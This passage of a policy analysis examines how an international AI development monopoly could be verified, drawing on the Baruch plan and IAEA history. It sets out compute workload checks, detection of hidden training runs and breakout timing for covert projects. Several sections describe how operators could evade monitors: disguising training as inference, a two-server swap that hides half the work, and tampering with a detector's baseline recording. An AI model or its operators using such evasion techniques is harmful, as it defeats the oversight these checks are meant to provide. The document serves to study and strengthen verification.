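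The two sides disagreed about who would have to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to surveyors near the beginning, while the United States would keep its bombs until controls were working. The consultants had presented this to American readers as an advantage, because if the plan broke down during the transition, the dangerous facilities would still be in the United States. A Soviet official could see the same arrangement as a good reason to refuse.

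The search for secret plants was also in dispute. During the talks on aerial and ground surveys, the Soviet expert, Professor Alexandrov, objected that the proposals had more to do with economic and other matters than with detecting illegal mining, and he declined to discuss those sections. His objection had some basis, since the Commission considered it inevitable that any adequate search would expose activities unrelated to atomic energy. The Soviet Union also opposed ending the great powers' veto over punishment, a change Baruch considered essential.

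The third report, in May 1948, admitted stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, criticises American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Williams emphasises that Stalin was pursuing his own bomb, while American officials increasingly thought they could keep their monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, expected it to last another ten or twenty years, and Baruch believed that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough.

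The failure is little evidence about whether international ownership would have made cheating easier to detect, because nobody tried it. It is evidence against the idea that the remaining inspection would be a minor matter. One of the two essential governments would not accept even surveys that look modest compared with inspecting an entire industry.

By 1950 the technical case had also weakened. Sumner Pike, acting chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to Acheson that uranium and thorium were still the only raw materials. But the Soviet Union had the bomb, and the United States had accumulated large stocks of uranium-235 and plutonium. The argument that the production chain was too long to hide holds only if a cheat must start at the mine. A government that keeps back part of an existing stock has to hide only storage and a bomb workshop, and the UN Commission considered the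 workshop almost impossible to find. Pike added that atomic power was developing slowly, which made the Authority's building work less important relative to its policing.

### Iraq and undeclared sites

Governments eventually adopted a system closer to the Soviet proposal than to Baruch's. Nations own their nuclear plants, and the IAEA inspects them. Under the standard agreement of the early 1970s, governments declared their nuclear material and inspectors checked the accounts, mostly at agreed points in declared plants. Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted these inspections, and the IAEA regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha.

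After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The programme mainly used electromagnets, as one of the wartime plants at Oak Ridge had. Iraq had built a plant for this at Tarmiya and was building another at Ash Sharqat. It had done some of the research at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not been entitled to enter. It had also extracted uranium from phosphate rock at a fertiliser complex. In 1946 the UN Commission had wanted inspectors to look for uranium produced as a by-product in this way.

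Iraq's bomb project counts against the claim that such projects are too big to hide. It was big, and foreign governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, but they missed its electromagnetic programme for years, partly because Western experts considered the method obsolete. The consultants had thought that builders would recognise new dangers, but here people who knew the modern methods overlooked an old one. Iraq is still not a fair test of the 1946 plan, because the IAEA had neither an international monopoly behind it nor the right to survey the country.

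The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in May 1997. States that choose to accept it must report on uranium mines, on research related to nuclear fuel even if it uses no nuclear material, on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and on every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit undeclared parts of a site, usually at a day's notice, and sample dust for traces of enriched uranium. Much of this resembles the Commission's list from 1946. Governments had not adopted international ownership, but half a century later they found that they still needed to search for undeclared activity.

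Experience under this system also supports the argument for a clear legal line. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. Iran replied that its agreement required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Under the Authority's rules, any national enrichment plant would have been illegal from the first day of construction, so Iran could not have used this defense.

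### What depends on uranium

The clear line is a legal one, so it could work for other technologies, but only if few people have an innocent reason to own the object it covers. In 1946, uranium had only limited commercial uses, and the Authority could supply uranium for them. AI chips have many everyday uses, so outlawing every large cluster outside the sole developer would shut down much of the computing industry. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly write that the nuclear supply chain appears easier to control without much disruption to industry, whereas companies already use AI throughout the economy. For AI, the line would be equally clear only at undeclared sites, since known sites would still need workload checks.

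The argument from scale depends much more heavily on uranium. It assumes two scarce raw materials with no substitutes, a series of factories that a cheat cannot skip, and the technology of the time. The UN Commission saw no basis for expecting that plants would soon become small enough to escape notice. But modern centrifuges need only a few percent of the electricity that the big wartime type of separation plant used, and Iran built one centrifuge plant inside a mountain. A secret AI project has one obvious bottleneck, the chips, but the same chips can do one run after another, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. Better algorithms also shrink the cluster a cheat needs, much as centrifuges shrank the plant.

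Accounting also depends on uranium being a physical material. Inspectors can weigh what enters and leaves a plant, so a diverted kilogram shows up as a shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Inspectors can count chips, but computation leaves no equivalent of the radioactive dust they can swab from a plant's walls.

The benefits of owning the plant don't depend on physics, so a sole AI developer could also design its data centers for easy inspection and train its staff there. But those benefits cover only the sites the developer owns. Under the 1946 plan, the Authority would have owned every place in the world where anyone could lawfully make bomb material. An AI project would own only a small part of the world's advanced chips unless its members also handed over their cloud industry.

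## Which checks on known data centers a monopoly removes

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that under an international monopoly, inspectors would not have to judge whether a state's large training run is producing a permitted or a forbidden system. They therefore expect less invasive monitoring, though states might lose some sovereignty and someone might still have to track chips.

A monopoly would remove some checks through the legal rule and others through control of the hardware. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it might control the supply chain for advanced chips and monitor where they go, while code and data analysis could remain decentralized. How much checking it would remove therefore depends on how much it owns. A training monopoly would reserve for itself only training runs above the threshold and leave the chips with states and companies. A chip monopoly would also own every advanced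 chip and rent out access. A supply monopoly would own the chips and control the factories that make them.

### If the body reserves only training

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors at known sites must confirm that operators have described their declared work truthfully, that this work meets the rules, and that the chips are not also doing undeclared work.

Under a licensing system, inspectors need to do all three. Suppose a company declares a licensed run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors have to confirm that the chips performed that run, test the finished model for forbidden abilities, perhaps search the training data for prohibited biological sequences, and check that the rest of the site was not training a second model.

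Under a training monopoly, inspectors no longer have to judge large training runs, and they have less need to confirm every declaration. Baker and colleagues note that enforcing a rule against certain kinds of development does not require verifying claims about everything else the chips do. Inspectors can measure how much computing went into development and examine only that part. They do not need to know which model a company uses to answer its customers, as long as the chips are not training a new one.

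This improves privacy, because the records of a training run include the model's weights, the data and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors may be able to tell whether chips are training at all from outside measurements such as power use.

A monopoly does not reduce the problem of undeclared work, because companies still own the chips, have lawful reasons to run them in huge numbers, and may still train models below the threshold. Inspectors therefore rely on compute accounting, in which the operator shows what its chips were doing for enough of the time that the remaining compute is too small for a forbidden run.

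The threshold determines how complete these accounts must be. The 290,000 chips in the earlier example could perform 10^27 FLOP, Forethought's limit, in 100 days. To rule out such a run over a year, the operator would have to account for about 73% of its chip time. The same chips could reach MAGIC's cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than two and a half hours, so the operator would have to account for 99.97% of the year's chip time. Inspectors would also have to check that several small lawful runs were not parts of one large run.

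### Why training is hard to recognise

Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, and a chip's power use does not directly reveal how much of it the chip is doing. Baker and colleagues report that chips can work at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the task, hardware and programming. Training also often repeats calculations to save memory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could claim that hidden work was this kind of repetition.

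Baker and colleagues describe a subtler trick involving two servers. In the same amount of time, one server can do 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, while the other can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that each server ran its slower task, and shows inspectors the results of 100 operations of A and 100 of B. In fact each server ran its faster task, so the operator did 200 operations of each and hid half the work. Each claim is plausible by itself, so inspectors would catch the trick only if they noticed that the operator had apparently assigned each task to the server that was slower at it.

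A state can also disguise training as inference. Scher and Thiergart think slowing a training run by about 20% might make it look like inference on many simple measurements, and a government determined to cheat could accept that slowdown.

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference even harder to tell apart. In this kind of post-training, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the ones that scored well. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference. A developer can do it on one group of chips and adjust the weights on another, so a large part of a training project may look like serving customers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software can currently tell training from inference, but this may become harder as the two converge.

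The founders of a training monopoly would have to decide whether the threshold counts reinforcement learning. If it counts only pre-training, inspectors can ignore reinforcement learning, but rivals can lawfully use reinforcement learning to make existing models much more capable. If it counts both, inspectors have to examine data centers that appear to be doing only inference.

### Methods for checking workloads

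Most of the technology for these checks is not ready. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart drafted rough estimates of how long each method would take to develop.

| Method | What inspectors learn or control | Estimated time to readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting the site down | The chips have no power, so they cannot train | Under 1 year |
| Limits on links between chips | Groups of chips cannot cooperate efficiently on a large run | Under 1 year |
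| Recorded signatures | Power use and similar measurements match earlier recordings of approved work | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | The operator's description of the work is accurate | 1 to 5 years |
| Chips that can only do inference | The hardware is too inefficient for training | 1 to 4 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring processors beside the chips | A trusted device records or restricts what each chip does | 2 to 5 years |

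Limits on the links between chips could hinder large-scale training while still letting chips answer written questions. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights, while chips answering questions mostly pass text in and out. Inspectors could have operators divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The inspectors could then check the cables and install cameras without reading any code. The limits might also block lawful work with images or video, and they will stop working if developers learn to train efficiently over slow links. They would probably do less against reinforcement learning, because a group of chips that only produces attempts needs new weights only occasionally.

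Inspectors can re-run small parts of a declared job and compare the results, but both sides have to trust the data center where they do it, since it will hold the operator's code and weights. If better technology is not available in time, a state can give inspectors more access instead. An inspector who may read the code on the chips can tell whether the chips are being used for training, but the operator then has to trust the inspector with its secrets.

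Researchers began testing some of these methods in 2026. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, answering prompts or training. Kimpson then built a detector that learned only what approved work looked like and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, despite five methods of disguising it. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

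This is better evidence than a test on known examples of cheating, because operators can always find new ways to hide it. But it comes from a single chip, and inspectors would need temporary access to the operator's machines to record approved work. False alarms would also be a bigger problem at scale. Kimpson's detector raised one in 8.8 hours of approved work, and at that rate 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors might cope by responding only when many chips triggered alarms at once.

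The recording is vulnerable to tampering. If inspectors forget to record some kind of approved work, the detector will raise constant alarms and they will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the detector may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Adding 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches that Kimpson used to set the alarm level stopped the detector from catching any hidden training of one kind.

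A meter for a whole building would be less intrusive than a sensor on every chip. In large-scale training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a way to follow this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings taken only twice a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

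They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one, varying the amount of work in each cycle enormously, worked well. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the operator also needed about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to train an equally good model. A cheat who needs that many more chips is also easier to catch by other means.

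The evidence for the meter is weaker than for the single-chip sensor because the meter's power readings were simulated. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also trigger it. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning has no such shared rhythm, so a meter would probably miss it.

Training is harder to detect when it is disguised. Kimpson and colleagues report that an earlier classifier by Rahman and Tajdari, which used the chips' own performance readings, identified training with about 98% accuracy in ordinary conditions but only 43% to 87% against the best disguises.

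*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device at the edge of the data center to record a short digital fingerprint of all the data going in and out. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. If it does, inspectors can be satisfied that the site was not doing something else. The method does not check whether the declared work is allowed. A training monopoly would settle this by law for large training runs, so the two complement each other.

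If none of these methods is good enough, inspectors can still ask for the power to be cut. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposed agreements and found that seven called for on-site inspectors, but only four for sensors outside the chips and three for re-running declared work. They think governments can still control known sites, because shutdown is always possible as a last resort. On this view, better methods mainly reduce how much lawful work a ban would interrupt, which is a large benefit because hospitals, banks and governments may depend on the same data centers.

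### If the body owns the chips

A chip monopoly removes many more checks. Baker and colleagues point out that if a rule limits how much computing power someone may own, inspectors do not need to know how the owner uses it and only have to look for undeclared clusters. Under a chip monopoly, the limit for everyone else is close to zero, so a company with its own large cluster is breaking the rules even if it only runs a chatbot.

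A customer that rents enough of the body's chips can train a rival model, so the body still has to monitor its customers as a verifier would monitor a data center's owner. The body would have several advantages over a verifier. It would hold every rental record, so a customer could not hide a training run by dividing it among several cloud providers. It could also choose the sensors and the links between chips when it built a site, and make inspection a condition of the lease.

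Tenants would have to accept this. A government might have to run its intelligence work on machines belonging to an organisation that included its rivals, and a company might worry that the sole developer would learn its secrets. The body could reduce these fears with technology that lets customers prove what their chips are doing without revealing the data, but that technology is unfinished, and a verifier needs it too.

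The body could avoid checking tenants by never letting them load their own software. Customers would send questions to its models and get answers back. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention this kind of access as a way to keep advanced AI from malicious users and rival states. It would make the data centers easy to control, but it would also reduce the whole cloud industry to a single supplier, and companies and scientists could no longer run their own models or simulations on advanced chips.

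Scher and Thiergart say that the benefit of centralising computing power comes mostly from where the chips are, not from who owns or uses them. If the international body owned chips in a national data center run by the host country's technicians, it would still need cameras and inspectors to check that nobody had tampered with them. A verifier could get much of the same benefit by having companies move their chips to a few monitored sites while still owning them.

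### If it also controls the factories

A supply monopoly would give inspectors no new information about the chips already at known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten treat controlling those chips as a separate task from keeping new chips out of the wrong hands and finding hidden ones. Controlling production mainly helps with new chips. It seems feasible because other stages of production besides TSMC's also have few suppliers. Three companies make the fast memory that advanced chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

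Control of chip production does affect workload checks in one way, because the body could order chips that keep secure records of their work, or chips that are efficient for inference and nearly useless for training. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the main weaknesses of relying on security features inside chips, and a body with a supply monopoly would at least choose the suppliers itself. Other states would still have to trust the body not to put secret features of its own into the chips.

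The gain would come slowly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world already has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and those would need other kinds of monitoring until they wore out or their owners replaced them. Scher and Thiergart warn that engineers could probably convert some of today's inference chips for training, so the new designs would have to be much more restrictive.

The body doesn't need to build AI for any of this. A treaty could require chipmakers to include the same features and let a verifier inspect the factories.

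### Why a flat ban saves the same work

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a regime forbidding everything in an easily identified class, such as all runs above a certain size, will uncover cheating faster than one that tries to separate acceptable uses of computing power from unacceptable ones. But they make this point about verified limits on states, before they turn to monopoly, and it applies equally to a ban under which nobody builds advanced AI.

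Their comparison is therefore fair to some alternatives but not to all. They contrast a monopoly with technology caps, under which inspectors would have to tell sanctioned systems from unsanctioned ones. That describes licensing well. But if the cap is just a limit on FLOP, nobody has to judge the system, as under a training monopoly.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft ban, still has operators declare their workloads and inspectors re-run some of them. It also provides for limits on the speed of chips and the links between them, to separate permitted inference from prohibited training, and limits on numerical precision, to separate AI from other work. A sole developer that left the chips in private hands would need the same kinds of checks on everyone else.

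| Arrangement | Must inspectors judge whether a large outside run is permitted? | Must someone check known chips for forbidden training? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed national training | Yes | Yes |
| Flat ban, no international developer | No | Yes |
| Training monopoly | No | Yes |
| Chip monopoly | No | Yes, among the body's tenants, unless it offers only finished models |
| Supply monopoly | No | The same, but easier as new chips replace old ones |

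A training monopoly is therefore easier to verify than licensing, but no easier than a flat ban. A chip monopoly may be easier to verify than a flat ban that leaves chips with their owners, but that advantage comes from taking the chips away, which a government could also do under a ban. MIRI's draft partly does this by limiting chips outside monitored facilities.

A monopoly may indirectly help keep the rule simple. Under a flat ban, every government that wants a better medical or military system has a reason to ask for an exemption. A sole developer can offer its own models instead, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have supplied nuclear fuel. Whether that satisfies governments depends on how much they trust the developer, and those with the strongest military reasons to want their own system will probably trust it least.

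### What happens when some outside runs are allowed

An exemption for particular purposes would bring back many of the checks that a monopoly removes. Suppose the members let a pharmaceutical company train a model above the threshold to design drugs. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company is training the model it described, which may mean re-running parts of the job. They would also have to examine the data and test the finished model, since a model that can design medicines might also help someone design a toxin. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may be unable to verify many important properties of a model even if they have the right one.

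Permission also makes forbidden training elsewhere at the site harder to spot. With no exemptions, a power meter reading that shows a large training run is strong evidence of a violation. Once the drug model is lawful, the same reading may be innocent, and the company could train something else at the same time or alter the model after the tests. Kimpson's experiment suggests this could badly affect automatic monitoring. His detector failed when recordings of approved work contained training, because it learned to treat training as normal. He was studying sabotage by the operator, but the detector would learn the same thing if inspectors had to record lawful training.

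Forethought's exception for runs that the project approves has the same problem, so the project would need testers and access to members' weights, just as a licensing body would.

The sole developer could keep the simpler rule, which makes every large training run outside it illegal, by training models for others itself. A pharmaceutical company would send its data to the international laboratory, which would train a drug model and either return it or use it to answer the company's questions. But the company would then have to give its most valuable data to the only organisation in the world allowed to build a more powerful model with that data.

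## How large a secret project must be to break the monopoly

A secret project breaks the monopoly if it reaches a forbidden capability before other governments find it, agree on what to do and shut it down. To prevent this, detection time plus response time must be shorter than breakout time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues include this test in a list of five things that designers of any verification regime must analyse: how soon others could discover a violation, how soon the violator could break out, whether states could disrupt the project in that time, where the major powers would stand if the regime collapsed, and how to get from the present situation to the regime. They add that the same security questions apply to an international monopoly.

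Creating a sole developer does not in itself help anyone detect a hidden data center, and governments need the same ability to disrupt a project whether or not the body that reports it also builds AI. It can lengthen breakout time if the body owns the advanced chips, because a cheat must then obtain chips before training anything. But its collapse could leave members worse off than the collapse of a licensing system would, because they would have closed their own laboratories. The founding is also a difficult moment, because the sole developer then has almost no lead over the laboratories it has just replaced.

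### How long a training run takes

A cluster of 10,000 chips like those in the earlier example (10^15 operations per second each, at 40% of full speed) does about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. At that rate, a single run would take the following times.

| Chips in the project | 10^24 FLOP (MAGIC's cap) | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP (Forethought's cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
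| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 58 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

The assumed speed is about right for an H100. Nvidia lists nearly twice as much, 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but marks the figure with an asterisk. According to *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a page from the chip-rental company Spheron, that speed depends on sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero, and the ordinary speed is 989 trillion. The chip is twice as fast in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which MIRI's draft ban assumes when it estimates the cost of training runs. A project that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve the times in the table.

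Breakout time also includes preparing for the run, which takes data, trial runs, staff and possibly a new building. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites figures from the research institute Epoch AI that put the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far at about four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt site at twelve months. Building in secret would presumably take longer.

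A project with a bigger cluster does not necessarily finish sooner, because the site takes longer to build. A project that spends four months building a site for 100,000 chips and nine and a half months training would reach 10^27 FLOP after thirteen and a half months. A million H100s draw up to 700 megawatts before cooling, so a site for them would be close to gigawatt scale and might take a year to build. Training would then take one month, so the larger project would finish two weeks earlier but have to hide ten times as many chips. A project could also spread its chips across smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that improved methods of training across several locations might let sites of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, in which case twenty of them would match the 100,000-chip site.

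The fastest breakout needs no secrecy. Under a training monopoly, a member state might lawfully host a million chips that answer customers' questions. It could expel the inspectors and reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. The other members would know immediately but would have less than a month to respond. MIRI's draft acknowledges the same weakness in its plan, which leaves existing chips in service. If governments instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, the draft estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A ban could in principle go that far, but a sole developer could not, because it needs the chips and factories itself.

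### Better methods shrink the project

The times in the table get shorter every year as better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. MIRI's draft cites the usual estimate, a threefold fall each year, which covers only pre-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the original figure as 2.83-fold a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements in post-training contribute a further threefold, which would make the total about ninefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared the training compute of models with similar estimated abilities and found yearly reductions ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it describes the method as quite unreliable because there were few data. A sixteenfold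 fall would be well inside that range. Nobody can say with confidence whether the true figure is closer to three or to sixteen, and the difference matters a great deal to a small project.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP after two years for an ability that takes 10^27 today | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^27 | 8 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^26 | 11 months |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 29 days |
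| Sixteenfold | 4 × 10^24 | 11 days |

A secret project can therefore finish sooner by waiting. If it starts a 10^27 FLOP training run on 10,000 chips today, it finishes in almost eight years. If it instead leaves the chips switched off for two years while the compute required falls threefold a year, it can then train an equally capable system in eleven months and finish within three years. During the wait there is no training to detect, only the hidden chips.

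Progress is also uneven. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the necessary arithmetic 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. After another such invention, inspectors would suddenly need to look for smaller clusters than before.

Researchers disagree about whether a ban on large runs would slow this decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives one reason to think it would. It attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of both changes depends on the scale of training, and developers' compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year. If that explanation is right, progress would slow once budgets stopped growing, and a small secret cluster would gain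 less from new methods than the average suggests. However, the evidence is partly extrapolation.

In an article defending its draft against the charge that countries would cheat, MIRI cites early research that weakens its defense. About two-thirds of the innovations studied needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP for their experiments. Limits on chips alone would then prevent only about a third of the progress. A researcher still has to show that a promising idea works at scale, which is harder without a large cluster. MIRI would also restrict the research itself, and its gut estimate is that progress might fall to about a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped. At that pace, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall threefold every three years, and an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today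 would still take more than 10^26 for six years.

Having a sole developer differs from a ban because the developer keeps running large experiments. Its discoveries continue to reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and they help a secret project if they leak.

### Catching up with the sole developer

A secret project can break the monopoly in two ways. It may catch up with the sole developer, so that the developer can no longer slow down safely. Or it may build something that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, even if the sole developer is far ahead. Imperfect detection is much less worrying in the first case, because a lead gives governments extra time.

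*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a follower takes to catch up with a leader that has paused. The model concerns a pause agreed between two rival countries, but its leader can stand for a sole developer that has stopped to work on safety. The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research, so it takes twelve months to catch up, twice its original lag.

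The twelve months are an assumption. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them. The more useful result is that a follower catches up faster the later it starts cheating, even though the gap in capability has not changed, because both countries' computing power doubles every six months in the model. A follower that starts after a year of pause needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. If inspectors take ten months to find a secret project, they leave two months to respond to one begun at the start of the pause, but they find one begun a year later only after the follower has overtaken.

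How quickly the time available shrinks depends on the follower getting new chips. Gan's follower is a country that keeps building data centers in the open. A hidden project that had to smuggle every chip would have trouble doubling its stock every six months, so the time would shrink more slowly. Tracking new chips therefore helps to preserve the sole developer's freedom to pause and to find hidden clusters.

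The sole developer can also slow down rather than stop. In a simplified version of the model, a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research is never overtaken. Under Gan's full assumptions, the leader could stay ahead using less than 1% of its computing power for research. This supports the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues that a large enough headstart can replace much of the policing. But the result assumes a weak follower, whose own research moves at about 13% of the leader's full speed when both have reached the same level. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months.

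A flat ban offers no such margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that caps on development could keep competitors near parity and, in an extreme case, maximise the number that are close to a breakthrough and tempted to cheat. A monopoly's main timing advantage over a ban is that its lead can grow, but that lead starts small. MIRI estimated in its 2025 draft that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A monopoly founded by only one of the two powers would therefore start with a lead of roughly six months. If both joined, the main early danger would be a member whose former laboratories had been at the frontier until the founding.

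### Crossing a fixed danger level

However large the sole developer's lead, a secret project could still reach a fixed level of capability, such as that of a modest system that might help a rogue group make biological weapons. MIRI's draft makes a similar argument about chips, that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips can do the same amount of computation whether the sole developer has a million chips or a hundred million.

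Suppose, in Gan's model, that the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and nobody responds. It passes the halted leader after twelve months. The leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and, at month 39.6, is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. The cheating has failed if all that matters is who finishes first, but for about two years the most capable AI in the world belongs to a secret project with weaker safety research.

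Whether finishing first protects anyone depends on what the leader can do afterwards. Gan's main calculations assume that the first arrival ends the danger from both projects, for example because the winner uses its AI to defend everyone. If both countries keep a two-year pause and this assumption holds, the probability of catastrophe is 7%. If the follower's project instead remains dangerous until it too is complete, the probability is 79%. Both numbers assume that unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which Gan presents as an input, not an estimate. The gap between them still shows how much the value of a lead depends on defence. MIRI's draft argues that defence may not be enough, because some attacks may stay cheaper than any protection against them, and because even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the new tools before defenders have finished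 using them.

Crossing a danger level could also help a secret project catch up. One danger level that worries many researchers is AI that can do AI research. In Gan's model, research is ten times as fast at the final milestone as at the beginning, with the same computing power. A secret project that reached this level might soon threaten the lead, which is an argument for treating the automation of research as a fixed danger even when the sole developer is far ahead.

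Governments would have to set a limit on training without knowing the dangerous level. MIRI's draft says that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP as a precaution. If the dangerous level is nearer 10^27, a project that exceeds the limit by a factor of ten has committed a serious violation but has not yet endangered anyone. The gap between the limit and the dangerous level gives inspectors extra time, but it shrinks with every improvement in methods unless members lower the limit too.

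### How many hidden chips are too many

The timing condition gives a rough limit on the size of a secret project. The largest tolerable cluster, in chips, is the danger level in FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip performs in the time governments need to detect and stop a project. One chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. If detection and response together take a year and the danger level is 10^27 FLOP, a project with fewer than about 79,000 chips cannot reach that level in time. If they take six months, the limit is about 159,000 chips. If they take a year but the danger level is 10^26 FLOP, the limit is about 7,900 chips.

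If better methods cut the number of chips needed threefold each year, the 79,000 chips would fall to about 8,800 after two years, or to about 310 if the yearly cut were sixteenfold. These limits also assume that the project starts training on the day it starts hiding chips. A project that waits for better methods may need far fewer chips, so the limit has to fall each year while the chips stay hidden.

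MIRI's article argues that the draft ban could tolerate some unmonitored chips. Its author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. The article gives several reasons to think a secret project could not make good use of them. Hidden chips break down over time, although the author knows of no good estimates of how fast. New chips would be hard to obtain because inspectors would monitor production. Researchers with the right skills are few enough to watch, and restrictions on research would slow the development of methods that make small clusters dangerous.

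There is a strong argument that a secret project could not catch up if the sole developer controls most of the world's chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research, so the covert project has one two-hundredth of the computing power used for research. If quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, the project would move at about a fourteenth of the speed and need about fourteen years to do what everyone else could do in one. Leaked methods would speed it up. *Additional research for Plan A* describes AI Futures Project's modelling of covert projects as a best guess and says that team members had different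 intuitions about it.

The same leakage looks much worse when measured against a fixed danger level. The 500,000 chips at the top of MIRI's range could reach 10^27 FLOP in 58 days, and even the 10,000 at the bottom could repeat GPT-4's training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Only part of the range is below the limit of 79,000 chips, and if the requirement falls threefold a year, none of it will be below the limit two years later. MIRI's argument can still hold, but only if the restrictions on research are effective. Without them, almost any cluster large enough to be worth hiding eventually becomes dangerous. A sole developer that keeps improving its own methods depends on keeping them secret, whereas MIRI's approach depends on the research not happening.

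Imperfect detection might also be tolerable because a government may decide not to cheat if the risk of getting caught is too high, even if it would probably succeed. Gan calculates that a 32% chance of detection within twelve months would be enough to deter a rival, given the model's values for winning, cooperating and racing. To reach 32%, inspectors would need to find a secret project in about 31 months on average. Gan says that no evidence guides some of these values, so the 32% is only an illustration.

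Deterrence at that level leaves a 68% chance that a project succeeds if someone tries it anyway. That might be acceptable against a rival government that weighs the punishment against the gains and would get only a temporary lead, but not if one success meant a catastrophe or if the cheat was a group that did not care about the punishment. To keep the chance of success below 5% in Gan's example, inspectors would have to find projects in about four months on average. Neither country would accept monitoring that intensive. The most either would accept, before the burden outweighed the agreement's benefits, would catch a cheat within twelve months only about half the time.

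## Finding unregistered chips and undeclared data centers

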